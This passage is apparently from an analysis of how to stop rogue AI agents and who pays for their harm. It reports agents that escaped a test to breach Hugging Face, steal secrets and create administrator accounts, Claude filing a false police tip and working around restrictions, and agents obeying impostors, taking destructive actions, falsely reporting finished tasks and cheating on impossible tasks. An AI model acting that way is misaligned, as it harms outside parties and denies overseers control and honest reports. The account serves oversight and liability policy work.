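The clearest missed opportunity was on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's staff knew that agents were scanning the network and sending messages through a shared server, but they let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

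OpenAI also says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but staff did receive an alert in June. They lacked a rule requiring them to stop the agents when they could not rule out danger.

Under OpenAI's new plan, its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

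On July 19, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to stop the runs after the first alert. Under the new limits, staff should have paused the agents by about 13:03. That could have prevented the agents from reading 956 stored secrets at 14:43, gaining full control of a machine at 15:59 and creating an administrator account at 16:48.

Several of these events happened on a Saturday (June 27 and July 11) or a Sunday (July 5 and July 19). An agent works at the same speed on weekends, so the people who can stop it need to be on call then too. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day.

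Even the deployer can struggle to find everything it needs to shut down. In the early hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By July 23, the company believed it had shut down all work involving the main family of models, but on July 29 it found another version still running.

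Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that response, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Hugging Face's account independently supports the dates of the intrusion, but not OpenAI's explanation of what its staff knew in June.

### When to tell outsiders

An outsider may not know an agent has acted on their system until the deployer tells them. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

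The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. But if it had named a real person and detectives had believed it, they might have questioned someone innocent. Only Anthropic's records could show that an AI model had written the tip, so the police depended on the company to correct it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed other unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

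The owner of the affected site can usually judge the impact better than the company can, though the company may be right about it. Anthropic could not know from Claude's records alone whether a police officer had read the tip and acted on it.

Google also assessed the harm itself. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes tests in May in which Google's Gemini accessed the systems of three real organizations. Google said that the organizations were notified and that the model had stopped in all three cases. Google reportedly did not announce the incidents at first because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage.

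A deployer can't notify anyone of an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation sessions for cases in which its models had reached real systems during hacking tests, and disclosed three in July. In September it disclosed a fourth, which dated from January. Raftari explains that the company missed it because the first review left out some sessions. The affected parties might have waited even longer to be told if Anthropic had not gone back to check those sessions.

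Deployers should have to notify an outsider when an agent logs in without permission, changes or copies private data, or submits false information. They should do so within 72 hours of discovering the incident, or immediately if the outsider can still prevent harm, for example by replacing a stolen password. Reading a public web page should not require a notice, because site owners would then receive so many notices that they would ignore the serious ones.

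A company that is worried about sending an inaccurate notice can send a short one before it finishes investigating and correct it later, as robotaxi companies do with federal crash reports. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the probable connection the same day it found it, long before reconstructing the attack.

### Why a stop request needs authentication

Someone who cannot reach the deployer might try telling the agent to stop. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to people who do not own them. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, and gave them email accounts, chat access and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents, and some tried to make them misbehave.

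Shapira and colleagues found cases in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. The agents were also vulnerable to people impersonating their owners, and the researchers warn against treating a displayed name as proof of authority. If an agent obeys anyone, a victim may be able to stop it easily, but a competitor could shut it down or a criminal could redirect it just as easily.

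Agents also sometimes reported completing tasks they had not completed. For example, one agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its entire email program during a dispute about keeping information confidential, and did not reliably check that the information was gone. If an agent replies that it has stopped, the affected party should therefore check its own logs for further activity.

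These results show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and had given the agents few restrictions. The agents also resisted some attempts, including a request to help send emails under a false identity.

A stop request should go to a separate control program that can cut off the agent's access, because the agent may misunderstand the request or fail to carry it out. The proof of authority required could depend on how much of the agent's activity the sender wants to stop. A website owner could ask for an agent to leave the site after proving control of it, perhaps by posting a code there. Stopping the agent everywhere would need approval from the deployer or a verified authority.

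A false request would then do limited harm, because a website can already block an agent from its own pages. The system would work only for agents whose deployers chose to install the control program, so an affected party would still need the four steps for other agents.

### What a safe stop means for software

Stopping a program immediately can cause damage, just as a robotaxi can by stopping in front of an ambulance. Suppose a company's agent is paying 400 suppliers and somebody stops it after 150. The other 250 are still unpaid, and if the agent had not yet recorded its last payment, its replacement might pay that supplier twice.

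The person who stops it can leave the task paused, reverse the completed steps or finish the rest.

| Choice | When it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Nobody yet knows what went wrong, and waiting does little harm | Other people or programs rely on half-finished work |
| Reverse | The system recorded every step and can undo it | Someone has already used the money or data |
| Finish | The remaining steps are known to be correct | The original mistake continues |

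What to do about the 400 payments depends on why someone stopped the agent. If the amounts were correct and the agent was misbehaving elsewhere, a person or simple program should finish the list. If the agent was paying a criminal's account, the company should pause the remaining payments and try to recover the first 150. Letting the same agent finish makes sense only if its behavior was not the reason for the stop.

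An agent's changes are easiest to reverse within one database, because many databases can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent that books a flight from one company and a hotel from another has no such protection, so if it stops after buying the flight, someone may have to pay a cancellation fee. Other actions, such as publishing a secret that someone then reads, cannot be reversed at all.

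For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance, mostly in large companies. Some feared that agents with permission to change data would do irreversible harm. They also worried about agents that kept giving themselves work with no clear owner to hit the "kill switch". Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which specializes in AI governance, so its contacts may be more worried than most. But the risk of irreversible changes is a good reason to plan how to stop an agent before giving it permission to change data.

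A good default is to let the agent finish its current step, prevent it from starting another and save a list of what it has done. Each payment should have a unique number so the bank can reject a duplicate if someone restarts the task. If the agent is causing serious harm, the operator should cut it off at once and repair any half-finished work later.

Outsiders cannot easily choose the least damaging option because they do not know the agent's task. A hosting company can help by suspending the machine instead of deleting it. Suspension preserves the machine's memory, so the deployer can then examine the unfinished work.

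Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that people should keep the last-resort authority to halt automated security systems, since every automated check inside them may be compromised. OpenAI's plan to end tests automatically when nobody answers is compatible with this as long as people can also stop a test themselves. Without the automatic stop, an agent could keep running because the person in charge was asleep.

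Agents also need a way to stop when a task is impossible. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat on ExploitGym had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Raftari recommends letting such agents report that they are blocked, ask for help or end the task. This would not control every agent, but it would remove one reason for agents to keep looking for ways around their limits.

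### Permissions that expire

A website can limit the damage from an abandoned agent by issuing credentials that expire unless someone renews them. At ten actions a minute, an abandoned agent can take at most 14,400 more actions on a 24-hour credential and 150 on a 15-minute one. If it is abandoned at a random moment in that period, it will have half as many actions left on average.

Credentials that expire quickly are also less useful to anyone who steals them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack found user credentials that people had accidentally published online, including 14 in one public dataset. If these had expired soon after their owners last used them, the agents would have had to find another way to get accounts. Within OpenAI, agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year, long enough for more than five million actions at the same speed.

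Letting credentials expire does not help if the agent can issue itself new ones. Agents did this at OpenAI and Hugging Face after stealing the keys used to sign credentials. The service that renews permissions therefore has to be out of the agent's reach.

Renewal must also depend on something the deployer does, because an abandoned agent can run indefinitely if a forgotten program renews its credential every 15 minutes. But asking a person to approve 96 renewals a day would defeat the purpose of an unattended agent, and the person would probably soon approve them without looking.

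A practical arrangement would use two time limits. The deployer's approval would last longer, perhaps a day, and the website would automatically renew the 15-minute credential while that approval was valid. If the deployer disappeared, the agent could keep running for up to a day, so the short limit would no longer cap an abandoned agent at 150 actions. But if someone complained, the website could refuse the next renewal, and the agent would lose access within 15 minutes even if the website could not cancel credentials it had already issued.

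The main drawback is that legitimate work sometimes stops too. A six-hour task needs 23 renewals of a 15-minute credential. If each renewal has a 1 percent chance of failing, perhaps because of a brief network fault, the task has about a 21 percent chance of interruption. If the agent paying 400 suppliers loses access after 15 minutes, it leaves 250 payments unfinished, just as a sudden stop would.

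Agents can reduce this problem by renewing their credentials early, retrying after a failure and saving their progress. Websites can also set different time limits for different actions. An agent that only reads public weather data could keep its credential for a day, while one that can send payments should have to renew every few minutes.

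## Who answers for harm done by a software agent

Someone harmed by a software agent may have to choose which of several parties to claim against, none of whom had to prove they could pay anything. In California, by contrast, a claim for injury by a driverless car can be made against a company that has proved it can pay $5 million.

The table compares the parties behind an agent with their nearest equivalents on the road.

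| Party behind the agent | Nearest vehicle role | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Owner and fleet operator | No registration, compulsory insurance or known fleet |
| Model vendor | Manufacturer | No permit, and often no knowledge of the finished agent |
| Hosting company | Landlord of the depot | Can shut the machine down but does not know the agent's task |
| Platform | Owner of the road | Can block an account but may not know whose it is |

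The deployer resembles both owner and operator because it decides what the agent may do and when it runs. The vendor resembles a manufacturer because its model selects the agent's actions. But Waymo tests a complete car, whereas the deployer of MJ Rathbun, the agent in the matplotlib case, assembled it from parts that nobody had tested together.

Permits affect how a state can respond to harm. In *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, Lansing (2026) compares Waymo's cooperation after the freeway ban with California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. California's DMV could restrict Waymo within days because Waymo needs its permits. No agency had issued OpenAI a permit to test hacking agents, so the state had to sue.

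### Why a software agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under their control, as an employee does. A program cannot legally agree to anything, own property or be sued. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it.

Claims over harm done by a software agent are harder to win than claims over harm done by an employee. An employer normally pays for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer was careful. Since a program cannot legally be negligent, the victim has to prove that the deployer was. However, a deployer cannot escape liability by arguing that the program was pursuing its own interests, as an employer sometimes can with an employee.

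Courts could instead compare the agent's conduct with a reasonable human's and make the deployer pay when the agent falls short, as Koopman and Widen propose for driverless cars and their manufacturers. This test would work for tasks people also do, such as paying invoices, but would be harder to apply to 700 agents attacking a website together.

Contract law has already adapted to programs. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed what they did. If an agent orders 400 chairs instead of 40, its deployer may have to pay for them, though the law excuses some mistakes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. These rules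 help people who chose to deal with the agent or its deployer, but not a stranger whose files it deletes.

### What a victim can claim today

A stranger harmed by an agent would most naturally claim that the deployer supervised it negligently, for example by giving it too much access or ignoring complaints. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $500. A deployer who skipped a $50 safeguard that would have prevented the loss was probably careless, but one who declined to spend $5,000 on constant supervision probably was not.

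Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible. He reasons that whoever receives a suggestion and can refuse it is responsible for acting on it. A model only returns text, which the agent program can carry out or refuse. This reasoning helps identify who could have prevented the harm, but it is a poor rule for deciding who should pay, because it would also make a hacked website responsible for accepting the agent's commands.

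A negligence claim may also fail if the loss is purely financial, because American courts often refuse compensation when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers because of a gas leak. Agents mostly cause financial losses, and it is uncertain whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The federal computer crime law lets victims sue over some losses of $5,000 or more, but it covers intentional break-ins, and a deployer can argue that they never intended one.

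A victim could also sue the vendor for negligence. In an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of using negligence law to govern the companies that develop AI models. He expects general tort law to be the main way of governing them until regulation becomes stronger.

One pending claim relies on negligent entrustment, the rule that can make someone liable for lending a car to an obviously dangerous driver. In a complaint excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a woman alleges that OpenAI failed to intervene as one of its users harassed and threatened her. The theory could apply to a vendor that keeps serving a deployer after warnings about that deployer's agent. It would do little for the agent's first victim, because the vendor would have had no warning.

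A victim who brings a product liability claim would not have to prove carelessness, but a court must first accept that the AI system is a product. Florida is testing this in a suit over ChatGPT, where two of the ten counts are for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In 2025, a federal judge let product claims proceed against Character.AI, the companion chatbot company. Both cases concern people who used a chatbot, whereas someone harmed by an agent may never have used the vendor's product. Strict product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, and the new EU product liability rules cover damaged data only if it wasn't used professionally.

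Platforms and hosting companies are the hardest to hold liable. Section 230, a 1996 US federal law, generally protects them from liability for material that someone else supplied, even after a complaint. GitHub would therefore probably not have to compensate Scott Shambaugh for the attack that MJ Rathbun published. A model vendor has a weaker argument for this protection because its own model wrote the text. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* explains that plaintiffs are also trying to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design and warnings instead of its content. In the European Union, a hosting service can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly.

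### California's AB 316

Vendors and deployers sued in California may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", in the words of Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The rule applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It comes from Assembly Bill 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and which took effect on January 1, 2026.

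The law's definition of AI covers systems that affect "physical or virtual environments", so the law should apply to robotaxis as well as software agents. It probably does not apply to a hosting company that only rented out a machine, since that company did not develop, modify or use the AI.

The excuse that an AI acted autonomously had some basis in older law. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that an independent force broke the causal chain between its conduct and the harm. An analysis for the California Legislature noted that no statute said whether an AI's autonomy could count as such a force. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that courts might struggle to apply ordinary ideas of foreseeability and blame when an autonomous system behaves in ways its developer did not foresee.

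AB 316 leaves much of that difficulty in place. Defendants can still use any other defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A vendor therefore cannot argue that the model acted by itself, though it can apparently still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. Lawyers at Baker Botts call the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

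Much of the argument will now be about foreseeability. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, suggests that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected behavior as a foreseeable result of weak safeguards. If he is right, the defense that AB 316 preserves may not help companies much in front of a jury.

A letter to Newsom supporting AB 316, published by the University of San Diego, gave two conflicting accounts of how much the bill would change. It warned that injured Californians would have no recourse if companies could blame their machines, but it also said the bill clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be. The second account is probably closer to the truth. Under AB 316, victims don't have to defeat the bad argument that the machine is to blame, but they still have to find a defendant and prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

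### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI both developed the models and ran the agents, so there is no question of whether to sue the vendor or the deployer.

The state makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a community. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state's AI safety law did not apply to the break-in, which may explain why Bonta turned to older, more general laws.

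California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, deliberately removed their safeguards for testing, and put them in an environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

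OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert, which seems to support that last allegation. OpenAI could answer that scanning its internal network did not show that agents would attack another company. But usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and a break-in is an obvious risk of testing hacking agents with their safeguards off. The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what the company said about its safeguards and whether it was true, not on foreseeability.

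Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with material that was already public.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than they were. It could also hurt the company, because a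 problem the whole industry has identified is easier to foresee.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties, return improperly obtained money and give up related profits. The penalties could be small. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000 if the court counted each incident as one violation. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement, or every customer who relied on one. The court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

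The nuisance claim is the less predictable of the two. A California appeals court upheld a similar claim in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one over opioids in 2021. OpenAI could argue that the break-in harmed one company and not the public. Bonta counters that any computer connected to the internet is at risk.

At a press conference, California Attorney General Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered his comments a week after the filing, and no court appears to have ruled since on whether OpenAI broke the law or on any other part of the case. Even if the state wins, Hugging Face will not receive the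 penalties and would need to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

### When the deployer is missing, broke or dead

A plaintiff can sue OpenAI, which can afford to pay. An individual deployer may be anonymous. If so, California lets the plaintiff sue an unnamed "Doe" and then demand identifying records from the vendor or host. This takes a lawyer's time, and the records may lead only to a false name.

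A deployer who is identified but bankrupt may pay only a small part of what a victim is owed. If the deployer's assets cover 10 percent of all debts, a victim owed $50,000 receives about $5,000.

If the deployer has died, the victim can claim against the estate by arguing that the deployer carelessly left the agent running with no end date. California generally allows only a year after a death to sue over the dead person's liabilities, so someone the agent first harms after that year may have no claim against the estate. An executor who knows about the agent and does not stop it could be liable for their own negligence, but many executors would not know it existed.

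Suppose an agent logs in to a small online shop with a leaked password and deletes its orders and backups. Restoring the data costs $20,000, and the shop loses $30,000 in sales. The agent uses a well-known vendor's model and runs on a rented machine. The hosting account, opened with a false name and a prepaid card, has $300 left. Nobody can find the deployer.

Today the shop would probably bear the loss, unless it had its own cyber insurance. It could sue the vendor, and under California's joint liability rule, a vendor that was only 5 percent at fault could owe the full $50,000. But the shop would have to prove that the vendor was careless or its model was defective, and that the law covers this kind of loss. The lawsuit could easily cost more than $50,000.

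The table shows how the main proposals would change this result.

| Proposal | Who pays the $50,000 |
|---|---|
| Vendor liability without proof of fault | The vendor pays all of it |
| Host liability after a warning | The shop, because nobody warned the host in time |
| Compulsory insurance | The deployer's insurer if there is a policy, otherwise the shop |
| Insurance with a guarantee fund | The fund, if there is no policy |
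| A $10,000 bond for each agent | The bond pays $10,000 and the shop bears $40,000 |
| Registration alone | The shop, unless the register leads to a deployer who can pay |
| Limited legal personhood | The agent's account pays $300 and the shop bears $49,700 |

### Making vendors or hosts pay

Lawmakers in Washington are mainly interested in making AI companies pay. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a separate discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally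 liable.

The best objection to automatic vendor liability is that the vendor may have done nothing wrong. It did not choose the agent's task and may have had no way to know that the password was stolen. If it has to pay anyway, it will charge careful customers for the carelessness of others, and deployers will have less reason to supervise their agents.

The law could spare vendors much of this cost by making them pay only when they cannot identify the deployer. European product law treats a seller who cannot name the manufacturer in a similar way. In the shop's case the vendor would still owe $50,000, but it would have a reason to check names before giving an agent access to its model. The rule would not help if the deployer was known but bankrupt, or ran a free model at home.

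A hosting company usually knows even less about an agent than the vendor does, so holding it liable without fault would be harsh. A fairer rule would make the host pay for harm that occurs after it receives a credible complaint and fails to act. This rule would not help the shop, since the agent had deleted everything before anyone complained, but it might help the agent's next victim.

Europe went in the other direction when the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system to harm them. It would not have helped the shop much, since it still required a defendant at fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and a possible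 replacement.

### Insurance, bonds and registration

Compulsory insurance pays victims even if the deployer is bankrupt or dead, provided the policy covers the agent. But a deployer who uses a false name is unlikely to have bought any. Hit-and-run drivers create the same problem for car insurance, and Britain compensates their victims through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund.

A similar fund for agents might be affordable. Suppose deployers insure 1 million agents, and untraceable agents cause 200 losses a year averaging $50,000. The fund would need $10 million a year plus its running costs, or a little over $10 per insured agent. Vendors could collect the money from their customers, so even deployers who bought no insurance would contribute.

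Insurers may reasonably object that nobody knows how many losses to expect, and that the losses may not be independent. A faulty update to one popular model could make thousands of agents misbehave on the same day. If 10,000 of them each caused a $50,000 loss, the total would be $500 million, or 50 years of the fund's income. A cap on each claim and on each year's payments would keep the fund solvent, but victims of a large failure would recover only part of their losses.

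A bond is money the deployer sets aside before starting the agent. The money is still available if the deployer later disappears, but the right amount is difficult to choose. A $10,000 bond covers only a fifth of the shop's loss, while a $50,000 bond would stop most hobbyists from running an agent. Setting the bond by what an agent can do would help, since an agent that only reads weather reports needs a smaller bond than one that can change a shop's database.

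Registration costs less but does not compensate anyone who is harmed. It would mainly help enforce the other rules, because a vendor or host could refuse to run an agent without a registered deployer and proof of insurance. The number of agents would make registration difficult. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that agents, service accounts and other machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. Registering each deployer once, instead of every agent, would avoid most of the paperwork.

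Hashim and colleagues explain that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. This requirement resembles California's vehicle permits, but it applies to the model and would not identify who deployed a particular agent.

### Giving the agent limited legal personhood

Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat some ownerless agents as limited legal persons, much as maritime law allows a claim against a ship. A court could seize the agent's operating money or order the "arrest" of its software. They argue that lawmakers can separate the rights and duties that usually go with personhood and assign only the ones they need. The agent would not need to be conscious or have the rights of a human.

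This helps when the deployer is dead and the agent earns its own money, because the victim can claim against the agent's funds without first finding a human. But a ship is usually worth something, while the agent in the shop's case has only $300. Its software may be worthless at auction, especially if anyone can download another copy, and seizing one copy might not stop the others.

Personhood could also protect the people behind the agent. A deployer might give a risky agent $300, let it cause a $50,000 loss and tell the victim to sue the agent. AB 316 might not prevent this in California, because it still allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". If the law made the agent an entity, a vendor could try to put most of the blame on it.

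Lawmakers could require each such agent to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance, and keep its deployer and vendor liable as well. With a $50,000 minimum, the shop would recover its full loss. But its protection would come from the required money, which a bond or insurance policy could provide without making the agent a person. Personhood is therefore most useful for an agent that has substantial assets and no living owner. In the more common case of a missing deployer with an almost empty account, a guarantee fund would be better because it could pay even if the agent ran on a home computer with no vendor or host involved.
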